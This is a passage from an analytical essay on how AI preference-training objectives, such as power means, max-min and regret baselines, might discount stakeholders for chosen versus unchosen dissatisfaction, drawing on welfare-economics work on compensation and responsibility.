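times as much as the same gain to A. At p = −1 the second factor is 9, so C's weight has to be 1/9 of A's before gains to the two count equally. At p = −9 it has to be 1/59,049.

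The discount could naturally stop when C has the same influence as A, because C then loses the priority that comes from being badly off but still counts as much as anyone else. Developers could increase the discount from zero at r = 0 to this limit at r = 1. At p = −1, they would do this by multiplying C's weight by 1 − (8/9)r. C's relative weight would then fall from 9 to 7.4 at r = 0.2, the value from the earlier calculation about foreseeable costs, and to 5 at r = 0.5.

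However, the floor changes during training. If C's score rises to 0.50 while A's stays at 0.75, a weight of 1/9 makes a gain to C count for only a quarter as much as a gain to A, even though C is still worse off. To avoid this, developers would have to recalculate the weight whenever the scores changed.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply a formula with the same three factors to a different problem, which is how to spend a limited budget for human feedback when an AI simulator guesses the rest of people's preferences. Each request goes to the person with the highest product of the expected improvement in accuracy, a fixed weight, and a factor that is larger when the existing data represent that person badly. The fixed weight reflects how important someone is to the application, so the method involves no judgement of responsibility. But the experiments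 give some idea of how a weight and an exponent interact.

Ding and colleagues doubled the weights of a random 10% of simulated people and spent enough of the budget to label 20% of the comparisons. When the exponent was 1, this group received over a third of the budget, and the accuracy of its data rose by 9 to 10 percentage points. When they doubled the weights and also lowered the exponent to −5, the group gained only about 4 points over the starting point. The stronger the priority for badly served people, the less the weights mattered. (These scores measure how accurate the training labels are, so the result carries over to satisfaction scores only by analogy.)

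### Why weights fail under max-min

In the max-min limit, the weights stop mattering altogether. Let m be the lowest score and w the weight of the person who has it. When p is negative, the lowest score has the largest power, so

w·m^p ≤ Σ wᵢuᵢ^p ≤ m^p.

Raising everything to the power 1/p reverses the inequalities, because 1/p is negative:

m ≤ W ≤ w^(1/p)·m.

As p falls towards minus infinity, 1/p approaches zero and w^(1/p) approaches 1 for any positive w, so both bounds converge to m. If w is 1/100, the upper bound is 1.58m at p = −10, 1.05m at p = −100 and 1.005m at p = −1,000. A smaller weight slows the convergence but doesn't change the limit.

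Pardeshi and colleagues note that the weights have no effect at this extreme. The same is true of the training method in *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025), which pushes a vector of rewards towards a target region. For ordinary values of p, the weights help determine the region's shape. In the max-min case, the region contains every vector whose lowest entry reaches a chosen level, whatever the weights are.

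The discount can lose its effect before p reaches the limit. Ding and colleagues prove that if exactly one allocation of their budget maximises the lowest score, the weighted and unweighted objectives both select it once p is below some finite value. Their theorem covers a finite set of allocations, whereas a real policy can vary continuously. Still, a modest discount may well do nothing when combined with a very negative p.

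C drops out of a max-min objective only if its weight is exactly zero. At a weight of one in a million, C still fully determines the objective. A discount such as 1 − r would therefore have no effect at r = 0.999 and would exclude C at r = 1. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because some methods designed to protect badly served groups, including the one from Chakraborty and colleagues, use the max-min objective.

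### Correcting C's score

A discount has to change the score itself to still affect the outcome in the max-min limit. One way is to credit C with some of the satisfaction that C chose to give up.

This requires an estimate of how satisfied C would have been without the taste. The earlier calculation put that figure at 0.75. Suppose instead that it is 0.65, and that something C didn't choose, such as writing in a dialect, accounts for the remaining 0.10 of the gap with A. The chosen shortfall is then 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40, and the corrected score is

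ũ_C = 0.25 + 0.40r.

The objective combines this number with A's and B's scores in the usual way. When r is 0.5, C's corrected score is 0.45 and C's relative weight at p = −1 falls from 9 to 2.78. When r is 1, the corrected score is 0.65 and the relative weight is 1.33, which is still above 1 because the correction does not remove the unchosen 0.10 of the shortfall. Lowering C's weight directly can't separate the two parts of the shortfall, since it reduces every claim C has.

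Suppose developers can make the trade from the base example in any amount, so that A and B each lose x units of satisfaction and C gains x. They can also reverse the trade at the same rate. The table shows the scores that maximise each objective, which is where training would stop under each design.

| Treatment of C | A and B at p = −1 | C at p = −1 | A and B under max-min | C under max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
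| No filter | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight cut to 1/9 of A's | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score corrected, r = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Score corrected, r = 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Excluded | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At p = −1, cutting C's weight to a ninth and fully correcting C's score give nearly the same result. Both leave C below the original 0.25, because A and B would each lose as much as C gains, and C's remaining priority is too small to justify that. Under max-min, the lower weight has no effect, but the correction does. C's corrected score of 0.65 is still the lowest of the three, so C determines the outcome, but only until A and B fall to C's corrected level. The correction therefore limits how much they have to give up for C.

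The formula also needs a rule for people like Jude, whose cultivated tastes lowered their scores from 0.95 to 0.75. At r = 1, they would count as better off than A and get about 62% of A's weight. Developers who agree with Cohen about Jude could cap the corrected score at the average.

### Serving C's former taste

The correction assumes that C's chosen shortfall is 0.40 whatever the system does. In fact it depends on the policy. A model that writes more metrically would please C more now, and might have pleased the earlier C less. It may seem more accurate to recalculate the shortfall for each policy. If v is the score that the policy would have received from C's former taste, the corrected score becomes

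u + r(v − u) = (1 − r)u + rv.

At r = 1 only v is left, so the objective uses C's former taste instead of the present one. This substitution resembles conditional equality, a rule from welfare economics for evaluating people's positions as if they all had the same reference tastes.

The two versions can select different policies. Suppose r is 1, and suppose A and B are each as satisfied with policy X as with policy Y, so that only C's scores affect the choice.

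| | C's present taste | C's former taste | Score with a fixed correction of 0.40 | Score with substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Policy Y | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The fixed correction selects Y, which C prefers, but substitution selects X. Nobody is better off under X, because only C before the years of ear training would have preferred it, and C no longer has that preference. With these numbers, substitution selects X whenever r is above 0.75.

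This seems to me a decisive objection to full substitution. Responsibility was supposed to limit what others must give up for C, and here A and B give up nothing either way. C's former taste helps measure how strong C's claim is, but it is a bad guide to what C should receive. A fixed correction uses the former taste only to measure the claim, since adding the same amount to C's score under every policy can't change which policy is best for C.

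However, the fixed correction depends on the policy under which it is measured. C's chosen shortfall is 0.40 under policy X but only 0.20 under Y. Using the smaller figure would raise C's relative weight under X from 1.33 to 2.78 at p = −1, with r still at 1. The system's behaviour before training is a reasonable reference point, but any choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Comparing people with their own best case

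Some existing training methods discount low scores without using responsibility at all. They compare each stakeholder's score with u*, the best score that a model tuned for that stakeholder alone could achieve. Training then tries to make the largest gap as small as possible:

minimise over policies: maxᵢ (uᵢ* − uᵢ).

Researchers call this gap regret or, when they measure errors instead of satisfaction, excess loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Savage (1951). *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes training for the lowest worst-case regret as an alternative to training for the lowest worst-case error.

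Their example shows what the subtraction is for. A model must give a single estimate for two data sources. The first always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The model can choose 0.3 or 0.6, and its error is the squared distance between the estimate and the outcome.

| Estimate | Error on the constant source | Error on the random source | Largest error | Largest regret |
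|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Training on the largest error selects 0.6, although 0.3 is closer to the two means overall. The random source dominates because no estimate can reduce its error below 0.25. Subtracting each source's lowest achievable error removes this advantage. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) likewise motivates the method by noting that one very noisy source can cause training to overlook the others.

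C, the careless rater from the base example, is in a similar position. If C clicks at random, even a model tuned for C alone would barely improve C's score, so the gap is close to zero. C's ratings then lose the priority that a max-min objective might have given them. Developers can get this result without deciding whether C was at fault.

For metrical prose, the result depends on what models can do. Suppose a model tuned for A or B alone could reach 0.90, and one tuned for C alone could reach only 0.35, because no available model writes good metrical prose. The gaps are 0.15 for A and B and 0.10 for C, so A and B now take priority. If a dedicated model could reach 0.85 for C, C's gap would be 0.60 and C would come first. C is equally responsible for the taste in both cases. Baseline subtraction therefore discounts people whom no model could satisfy, but not people with a cultivated taste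 that a dedicated model could easily satisfy, however much that taste conflicts with what everyone else wants.

It also discounts people whose ceiling is low through no choice of their own. If C writes in a language that models handle badly, 0.35 might again be the best that a dedicated model could do, and C would lose priority just as the lover of metrical prose did. Konti and colleagues address a medical version of this problem by training a model to predict outcomes for patients who have had different combinations of tests. They prove that extra tests can never increase the best achievable error, provided the model can ignore them. Patients with few tests therefore tend to have a higher best achievable error, and presumably most of them didn't choose which tests to have.

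The subtraction makes sense in that setting because training can't supply test results that nobody collected. Still, a gap of zero only means the model can do no better with the information it has. A hospital could order more tests, and a developer could collect more text in C's language, but a regret objective wouldn't show that either was worth doing.

Agarwal and Zhang give another reason for caution. In a second example, one policy would be perfect for one group and terrible for another, so the first group's regret is measured against a very demanding baseline. Minimising the largest regret then leaves the second group with an error of 0.9 instead of 0.4, to spare the first group an arbitrarily small increase on an error of 0.5. Agarwal and Zhang concede that ordinary worst-case training arguably makes the better choice here. A stakeholder can similarly gain priority by having an ideal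 policy that suits them very well, even if nobody else could accept it.

The form of the comparison matters as well. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), which studies decisions such as loans that affect a bank, an applicant and a regulator, includes a ratio version from bargaining theory, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It maximises the smallest value of

(uᵢ − dᵢ) / (uᵢ* − dᵢ),

where dᵢ is what party i gets if there is no agreement. If we set every d to zero and keep C's ceiling at 0.35, A and B have 83% of their best case and C has 71%. The ratio gives priority to C, whereas the difference gave it to A and B.

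Recent work applies baselines of this kind to preference training. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) gives performance guarantees for each group relative to the best fixed mix of outputs for that group. The main practical difficulty is estimating the best case. Konti and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly training several kinds of model on one group's data and testing them on held-out patients from the same group. They then assume that the group could do somewhat better than its test results, with a wider margin for small groups, because a pessimistic estimate would hide part of the group's excess loss and reduce its weight. Their full method reduced worst-group error by up to 79% compared with other methods, but it also changed how groups share information, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

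Small groups of stakeholders would need the same protection. A model trained only on C's few comparisons might serve C worse than a shared model does, and a developer could mistake that result for the best any model could do for C.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, also start from what people lose compared with their own ideal, but their policy is almost the opposite of a responsibility filter. They train a model to plan group holidays and aim to give more weight to travellers who sacrifice more by joining the group. Calculating everyone's ideal trip would take a lot of computation, so they use the difficulty of a traveller's demands as a proxy. In their example, a traveller with four strict requirements and two mild preferences gets a weight of 0.67, while one with only two mild preferences gets 0.09. On a benchmark of 650 planning tasks, the method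 improved both group utility and group fairness over the untrained model, while the three other scoring methods they tested made fairness worse.

The proxy can't distinguish someone who loses a lot by joining the group from someone who would be hard to please on any trip, and the weights don't depend on where a demand came from. A wheelchair user's need for step-free routes and a cultivated insistence on famous restaurants could count equally. But because the method adds up individual demands, developers could apply a responsibility score to each demand instead of to the whole person. If two of the four strict requirements in the illustration were fully chosen, leaving them out of the calculation while counting the other requirements in full would lower the traveller's weight from 0.67 to 0.42.

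### What each design needs to know

Four of the designs need some judgement of r. Correction and substitution also depend on how C would have rated outputs without the taste, and C has never provided such ratings. A rough estimate of one number might be enough for a fixed correction, but substitution needs a whole reward model for a taste that C no longer has. Baseline subtraction needs a number that developers can at least try to measure by training a model for C and testing it.

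| Design | What the objective uses for C | Effect under max-min | What developers need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Nothing, once r passes a threshold | C has no influence | Whether r is above the threshold |
| Lower weight | u, with a weight that falls as r rises | None, unless the weight is exactly zero | r, and current scores if the discount is to stop at equal influence |
| Corrected level | u + r × chosen shortfall | Limits what others give up for C | r, and C's score without the taste under one reference policy |
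| Substitution | (1 − r)u + rv | Favours policies that suit C's former taste | r, and the former taste's score for every policy |
| Baseline subtraction | u* − u | The largest gap decides the outcome | The best achievable score for every stakeholder, and nothing about responsibility |

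## Can one rule make up for bad luck and stay neutral about choices?

A responsibility filter is supposed to make up for disadvantages that people didn't choose and leave them with the results of what they did choose. Economists who stated this precisely in the 1990s found that these are two separate aims, and that often no rule can fully achieve both.

Walter Bossert, Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet did much of this work, and Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006) survey the results in *Compensation and Responsibility*. In their basic model, someone has a fixed amount of a resource, such as money, to divide among a group of people. A person's welfare u depends on the amount x they receive, on a circumstance y such as health or family background, and on z, which covers whatever they are responsible for, such as effort or taste. People can't transfer their health or upbringing to each other, so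 the only way to make up for a low y is with extra x.

The compensation principle requires people who differ only in y to end up equally well off. The natural reward principle requires people who differ only in z to receive the same x. It is called "natural" because the rule adds no bonus or penalty to what people's choices already bring them. Either principle is easy to satisfy alone. Dividing the resource equally satisfies natural reward but does nothing for people with a low y, while equalising everyone's welfare satisfies compensation but gives more of the resource to people with expensive tastes.

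The model leaves open what belongs in y and what in z, so Dworkin and Cohen could both use it and still disagree about C. Fleurbaey (2007) argues in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* that luck always belongs in y, even for people who take risks deliberately. Gamblers may be responsible for gambling, but they don't control whether they lose, and few of them want to. On this view, C's taste for metrical prose could go in z while the unforeseeable part of its expense goes in y. The earlier calculation that gave C an r of 0.2 divided the shortfall in the same way.

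### Same compensation, different rewards

Fleurbaey and Maniquet begin with an example in which welfare is

u = (x + y)z.

Here y is social background and z is personal effort. Each can be 1 or 3, so there are four groups, all of equal size. There are four units of the resource per person. The table compares two policies.

| Background y | Effort z | x under policy A | u under policy A | x under policy B | u under policy B |
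|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 18 | 8 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 6 | 27 |

Both policies satisfy the compensation principle, because background makes no difference to welfare among people who make the same effort. But policy B rewards effort much more. Someone with an effort of 3 is nine times as well off as someone with an effort of 1 under policy B, compared with three times under policy A.

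Policy A also satisfies natural reward, since x depends only on background. Policy B follows a utilitarian view of reward, which selects the policy with the highest total welfare among those that compensate for background. An extra unit of x adds 3 to the welfare of people who make the greater effort and 1 to that of the others, so policy B gives the others as little x as compensation allows. With one person from each group, total welfare is 60 under policy B and 48 under policy A.

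Fleurbaey and Maniquet think the disagreement is about what it means not to mind an inequality. Supporters of the neutral view think the state should leave such an inequality alone, while utilitarians think it should ignore the inequality and do whatever produces the most good overall. Dworkin, Arneson and Cohen lean towards neutrality. A few economists who work on equality of opportunity, including Roemer, take the utilitarian view.

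The utilitarian view doesn't always favour effort. If welfare is instead 20 − 100/((x + y)z), people who are badly off gain more from each extra unit. Policy A then leaves the two effort groups with welfare of 3.33 and 14.44. A utilitarian who still gives people from the poorer background two extra units would choose 6.86 and 12.41, which narrows the gap. So the reward for a choice depends on how welfare is measured, and a developer would need to be confident about the scale of the satisfaction scores before relying on this view.

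The two views differ over whether someone with expensive tastes, like C, gets no extra help or gets less help than other people. If a unit of training effort does less for C than for A, a utilitarian would move effort from C to A. Lowering C's weight until C and A have equal influence has a similar effect, because equal gains to either then count equally, as in a plain sum. In the earlier example, lowering the weight cut C's score from 0.25 to 0.19, which supporters of natural reward could fairly call a penalty.

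### When a circumstance and a choice interact

In Fleurbaey and Maniquet's next example, the two principles conflict. The groups and the total resource are the same, but welfare is now

u = xz + y.

People with a higher z get more welfare from each unit of x, while y adds a fixed amount. A person with y = 1 therefore starts two units of welfare behind a person with y = 3. Closing this gap takes two extra units of x if both have z = 1, but only two-thirds of a unit if both have z = 3. Natural reward requires the same x for everyone with the same y, so the extra x for a low y can't depend on z, and no single amount closes the gap in both cases.

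| y | z | x under policy A1 | u under policy A1 | x under policy A2 | u under policy A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.33 | 14 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.67 | 14 | 3.5 | 13.5 |

Policy A1 compensates fully, but it gives different amounts to people in the same circumstances. It gives more to those with the lower z when y = 1, and more to those with the higher z when y = 3. Policy A2 treats people in the same circumstances alike, but it doesn't compensate correctly. Those with the worse circumstance end up one unit behind among people with z = 1, and one unit ahead among people with z = 3.

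The problem doesn't arise with u = (x + y)z, because two extra units of x make up for the poorer background however much effort people make. As *Distributing fairly* (2015) explains, the conflict appears when what people are responsible for affects how much circumstances matter relative to transfers. Fleurbaey and Maniquet give an exact condition for the case where x adds directly to welfare, so that u = x + v(y, z). Both principles can hold for every possible population only if v is the sum of one term that depends on y and another that depends on z. The product v = yz fails this condition, because closing the gap between y = 1 and y = 3 takes two units of x when z is 1 and six when z is 3.

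Dworkin's envy test runs into the same difficulty. To cover non-transferable disadvantages, the test has to compare x and y together, so an allocation fails if anyone would prefer another person's combination to their own. An allocation that passes satisfies both principles, and *Defining fairness* (2015) links many versions of both to this test. With u = (x + y)z, only policy A passes. With u = xz + y, suppose y and z are both 1 for one person and both 3 for another. The worse-off person feels envy unless they get at least two more units of x than the better-off person, who feels envy if that difference is more than two-thirds of a unit, so no allocation passes.

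Fleurbaey and Maniquet argue against giving compensation priority just because people can't help their circumstances. If people are responsible for a low z that makes help less effective, then fully closing their gap means compensating them for their z as well as their y. Some economists reply that a poor circumstance can also reduce what people get out of their own effort, and that they shouldn't have to bear that loss either. Both arguments seem right about the cases they describe.

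### Four people and four units

Fleurbaey and Maniquet prove that full compensation is incompatible even with a much weaker version of natural reward. This version requires only that if one person gets more than the average share, no one in the same circumstances gets less than the average.

Their proof needs only four people, whom we can place in an AI setting. A developer has four units of effort to divide. The system supports each person's language to some degree in writing and in speech, and each person cares to some degree about writing and speech. A unit of effort does more for people whose language has good support in the medium they care about:

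u = x × (writing support × interest in writing + speech support × interest in speech).

| | Writing support | Speech support | Interest in writing | Interest in speech | Welfare per unit of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Eva | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Dan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Ana and Eva have the same interests, so compensation requires them to be equally well off. Eva must therefore get 25% more effort than Ana. Ben and Dan also share interests, so Ben must get 25% more than Dan. Ana and Ben have the same language support and must be on the same side of the average of one unit. The same goes for Eva and Dan.

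Suppose Ana gets more than one unit. Then Eva also gets more than one. Ben must get at least one because Ana is above the average, and Dan must get at least one because Eva is. The total is more than four, which is impossible.

Suppose instead that Ana gets less than one unit. Ben can then get at most one, so Dan gets less than one, so Eva can get at most one. The total is less than four, and some effort is left over.

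If Ana gets exactly one unit, Eva gets 1.25. Dan must then get at least one, so Ben must get at least 1.25. The total is at least 4.5, but there are only four units, so no division works.

A single counterexample shows that no rule can satisfy both requirements in every population. A rule can still satisfy both in some populations, such as one where everyone has the same interests. But the conflict extends beyond this example. Fleurbaey (2012) reports in *On Fair Compensation* that it is generally impossible "to compensate fully and only" for differences in personal resources when people's preferences differ.

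### Two compromises

Economists have proposed two main families of rules, each keeping one principle in full and part of the other. *Redistribution and compensation* (Fleurbaey and Bossert, 1996) identifies the requirements that single out versions of each family.

Conditional equality uses a reference taste. It divides the resource so that everyone would be equally well off if they all had that taste. If ũ is the welfare function of someone with the reference taste, the rule is

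ũ(xᵢ, yᵢ) = ũ(xⱼ, yⱼ) for every pair of people i and j.

Egalitarian equivalence uses a reference circumstance ỹ. It makes each person exactly as well off, by their own lights, as they would be with ỹ and an amount x̃ that is the same for everyone:

uᵢ(xᵢ, yᵢ) = uᵢ(x̃, ỹ) for every person i.

(When there isn't enough of the resource to reach equality, the better-off people get nothing and the rule equalises among the rest.)

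Policy A2 is an example of conditional equality. With a reference z of 2, people with y = 1 would have 2 × 4.5 + 1 = 10 and people with y = 3 would have 2 × 3.5 + 3 = 10. Policy A1 is egalitarian equivalence with a reference y of 2 and an x̃ of 4. People with z = 1 get the 6 units of welfare they would have with those values, and people with z = 3 get 14.

If the reference taste is fixed in advance, conditional equality fully satisfies natural reward, because nobody's actual taste enters the calculation. It guarantees full compensation only between people with the reference taste. Egalitarian equivalence compensates everyone fully, but guarantees equal resources only to people in the reference circumstance.

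Conditional equality is also hard to avoid if the division must ignore tastes completely. Suppose a rule always selects a single division, never changes it when tastes change, and equalises welfare at least when everybody shares some particular taste. The division it selects in that case must then be the one it selects in every case, so the rule is conditional equality with the shared taste as the reference.

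Neither rule compares one person's welfare with another's. Conditional equality uses a single reference function, and egalitarian equivalence compares each person's position with one the same person might have been in. This would be an advantage in AI training, where people's comparisons of outputs can't reveal who is less satisfied. But developers would need information that ordinary reward models don't record, such as how much extra effort would make C indifferent between having a badly supported language and a well supported one.

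Another way to reduce the conflict is to apply one of the two principles only to group averages. For income redistribution, Bosmans and Öztürk (2021) show in *Equality and responsibility* that equal transfers to people in the same circumstances are compatible with equal average incomes across circumstance groups, and that equal incomes for people with the same responsibility characteristics are compatible with equal average transfers across responsibility groups. Policy A2 satisfies the analogue of the first combination, since average welfare is 10 whether y is 1 or 3. A developer who compared only the average satisfaction of different language groups would therefore find nothing wrong with A2, although half the people with the worse circumstance are behind their counterparts and the other half are ahead.

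*Separable utility and taste-independence* (Matsui, 2021) avoids a related conflict in a model of income tax by restricting which preferences people can have. Its key assumption is that people with the same wage but different tastes for work can reach the same level of welfare, since those who earn less have more free time. This may be reasonable for work and leisure, but it rules out expensive tastes.

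### C's language and C's taste

Suppose C now has both a badly supported language and a cultivated taste. Let x be the training effort spent on a person and y the level of support for their language, either 1 or 3. Let z be 3 for people with ordinary tastes and 1 for people who love metrical prose, because a unit of effort improves metrical prose less. Each person's welfare is xz + y, and developers have 16 units of effort to divide among four people.

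| Rule | C: badly supported language, metrical taste | Badly supported language, ordinary taste | Well supported language, metrical taste | Well supported language, ordinary taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional equality, ordinary taste as reference | 4.33 | 4.33 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Conditional equality, metrical taste as reference | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, good support as reference | 5.33 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
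| Egalitarian equivalence, bad support as reference | 4.67 | 4.67 | 2.67 | 4.00 |

Developers who want to avoid subsidising tastes would probably choose conditional equality with the ordinary taste as the reference. C then gets the same effort as someone else with the same language. But C ends up 1.33 units of welfare behind the person who shares C's taste and has a well-supported language. They differ only in language, so the filter has failed to make up for something C didn't choose.

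They could remove this gap by making the metrical taste the reference. C would then have the same welfare as the other lover of metrical prose. But people with ordinary tastes and a badly supported language would get more help than they need, and would end up four units ahead of people with ordinary tastes and a well supported language.

Egalitarian equivalence with good support as the reference removes the effect of language for everybody. To do this, it gives C a third more effort than someone with the same language and an ordinary taste. Anyone who wanted a filter to stop C from getting extra help for a chosen taste will object. Using bad support as the reference equalises effort among people with the badly supported language, but it gives the lover of metrical prose with a well-supported language less than the person with an ordinary taste.

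The choice between the two rules may depend on what C could have foreseen. If C knew that metrical prose would be especially hard to get in a badly supported language, C is at least partly responsible for the extra help needed to make up for the language, and conditional equality seems fair. If C didn't know, the interaction looks more like bad luck, which is a reason to prefer egalitarian equivalence.

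The same problem affects satisfaction scores. The earlier correction for C's taste assumed that the chosen and unchosen parts of the shortfall add up. Suppose A scores 0.75, someone with only the language problem scores 0.65, someone with only the metrical taste scores 0.45, and C, who has both, scores 0.25. Given C's language problem, the taste lowers C's score by 0.40. Given C's taste, the language problem lowers it by 0.20. These add up to 0.60, but C is only 0.50 behind A.

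The extra 0.10 comes from counting the interaction in both calculations. Developers who treat the interaction as chosen would correct C's score to 0.65, as before. Those who treat it as bad luck would correct the score only to 0.55, which raises C's relative weight at p = −1 from 1.33 to 1.86. C is fully responsible for the taste in both cases, so a precise value of r doesn't determine how much of the shortfall to discount.

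### What could developers divide?

In the economists' model, if one person gets a unit of x, nobody else gets it. A single policy, by contrast, gives everyone who uses the system the same behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as giving a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Developers could split those probabilities between styles, for example by having the system write metrically 30% of the time. But everyone would get the same mix, so A would also get metrical prose 30% of the time.

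Personalised behaviour is closer to x. According to *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), researchers can often represent individual users' rewards with shared factors and separate coefficients for each user. They can also merge policies specialised for different preferences, or steer the output during generation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation within limits that preserve universal standards. Where personalisation takes almost nothing from other people, no filter is needed, so the model applies only to whatever remains scarce, such as the work needed to make C's version good.

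Training effort is scarce in this way. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes a fixed training budget as shares for different sources of data, such as tokens for different languages. The shares can't be negative and must add up to the whole, like a division of x. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives a sense of how much languages compete. When a model's coverage grew from 50 languages to 200, restoring the average loss, a measure of prediction error, took about 1.92 times the original compute. At that level, 32 of the original 50 languages still did worse than before. Preserving performance on all 50 took about 2.32 times the original compute.

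However, training effort isn't purely private. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) explains that training on one language can also improve performance in others, so a language that helps many others needs a smaller direct share of the budget. A developer might help C most by training on a related language that C doesn't speak. Usable text in each language is also limited. In the economists' basic model, developers can always make C better off by giving C another unit of x. Here they may run out of text before they have fully compensated C, even with plenty of money left.

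Data collection probably fits the model best. Ding and colleagues' budget for human feedback is a fixed amount to divide among people, and each request mainly improves the system's knowledge of the person who answers it. Natural reward would give C and a neighbour who speaks the same language the same number of requests, whatever their tastes. Compensation might require more requests for C if metrical preferences in that language take more examples to learn.

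Both principles make sense for these resources, and they still conflict. Conditional equality and egalitarian equivalence could guide the division, with allowances for spillovers between people and limits on the data.

### When everyone gets the same policy

Many decisions about an AI system's behaviour still apply to everyone. Compensation makes sense for a single shared policy, because developers can ask whether people who share C's taste get the same satisfaction in different languages. Natural reward doesn't help them choose a policy, because everyone receives the same one, so in a trivial sense every policy treats people equally. Fleurbaey and Maniquet say that natural reward "cannot even be conceived" in models that describe only people's outcomes.

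They also show why an observer can't tell from outcomes alone whether a policy is neutral. Suppose welfare is (x + y)z²/2 instead of (x + y)z. Policy A, which gives five units to everyone with y = 1 and three units to everyone with y = 3, now produces welfare levels of 3 and 27. Policy B produced the same levels under the original formula by favouring people with a high z. Producing policy A's original levels of 6 and 18 would now mean giving people with a high z eight units less than others in the same circumstances. An auditor who saw only the scores therefore couldn't tell neutral treatment from a bonus or a penalty for a high z. Every objective built only from stakeholders' scores, including the power mean, has the same limitation.

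Conditional equality uses the reference taste to determine how much of a divisible resource C gets, and C can spend that share on metrical prose. But developers can't divide a shared policy, so the objective has to apply the reference taste to the policy itself. This caused the problem with substitution, which could select a policy that suited only C's former taste.

The utilitarian view of reward is still usable, because it needs only outcomes. Economists have developed two objectives that combine it with compensation, and both group people by their circumstances and by what they are responsible for. Min-of-means calculates average welfare in each circumstance group and maximises the lowest average. Roemer's mean-of-mins finds the lowest welfare among people who are alike in what they are responsible for, then maximises the average of these minimums. Suppose two tastes are equally common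 among speakers of each of two languages. In the first language, people with one taste get 2 and people with the other get 30, and in the second language these numbers are reversed. Average welfare is 16 in both languages, so min-of-means shows no disadvantage to correct. But people with the same taste are 28 units apart depending on their language, and mean-of-mins gives this outcome a value of only 2. Mean-of-mins therefore seems better if the aim is to compensate individuals.

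Fleurbaey and Maniquet also report a more flexible version, which uses two power means, one inside the other:

W = (Σ_z p_z M_z^μ)^(1/μ), where M_z = (Σ_y p_y u_yz^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here u_yz is the score of people with circumstance y and taste z, and p_y and p_z are the population shares of each circumstance and taste. The inner formula combines the scores of people who share a taste, and its exponent ρ sets the priority for those with worse circumstances. The outer formula combines the results across tastes, with exponent μ. If μ is 1 and ρ is below 1, the objective gives priority to people who are badly off because of their language, but not to people who are badly off because of their taste.

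We can test this on the four scores of 0.75, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.25, assuming groups of equal size. The table shows how much a small gain to C counts relative to the same gain to each of the others.

| Compared with | Ordinary power mean, p = −1 | Nested version, ρ = −1 and μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported language, metrical taste (0.45) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Badly supported language, ordinary taste (0.65) | 6.8 | 1.4 |
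| Well supported language, ordinary taste (0.75) | 9.0 | 1.9 |

C keeps full priority over the person who differs only in language, but loses most of the priority that came from taste. The discount still applies as ρ approaches minus infinity, where unequal weights in a single power mean have no effect. The objective then becomes mean-of-mins, so C counts exactly as much as the worst-served person with an ordinary taste. Developers would need to group people by taste and circumstance, but not to estimate how satisfied C would have been without the taste.

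The nested version still isn't neutral about choices, and it doesn't guarantee compensation either. In the example u = (x + y)z, both min-of-means and mean-of-mins give policy B a value of 15. They give a higher value, 15.5, to a policy that takes the last two units of the resource from people with y = 1 and z = 1 and gives them to people with z = 3. The scores of the people who lose those units fall from 3 to 1, while people with the same z and a better circumstance stay at 3. If a shared policy produced the same pattern of scores, C would be among the losers, because C has both the badly supported language and the taste that is hard to satisfy.

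## Could a system tell chosen dissatisfaction from unchosen?

Applying a discount to an individual requires a responsibility score, and using the nested power means requires classifying differences between people as either circumstances or tastes for which they are responsible. Ordinary preference data include neither the score nor this classification, because each record contains only two outputs and a user's choice between them.

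### Two people with the same answers

Suppose Mia grew up in a family that read verse aloud every evening, and she has never enjoyed ordinary prose. Tom enjoyed it until he was thirty, then trained his ear because he wanted to become a more demanding reader. They now have the same taste. For both, a metrical answer has a reward two points higher than a plain one, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that each will pick the metrical answer 88% of the time. A thousand comparisons from Mia will differ from a thousand from Tom only by random variation.

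More comparisons won't help. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the taste is cultivated, after the data = odds before × P(data | cultivated) / P(data | unchosen).

The probability of each answer depends only on present rewards. Mia and Tom have the same present rewards, so they are equally likely to give any answer, and the fraction equals 1. If developers start out thinking that 30% of people with this taste cultivated it, they should still think so after a million comparisons.

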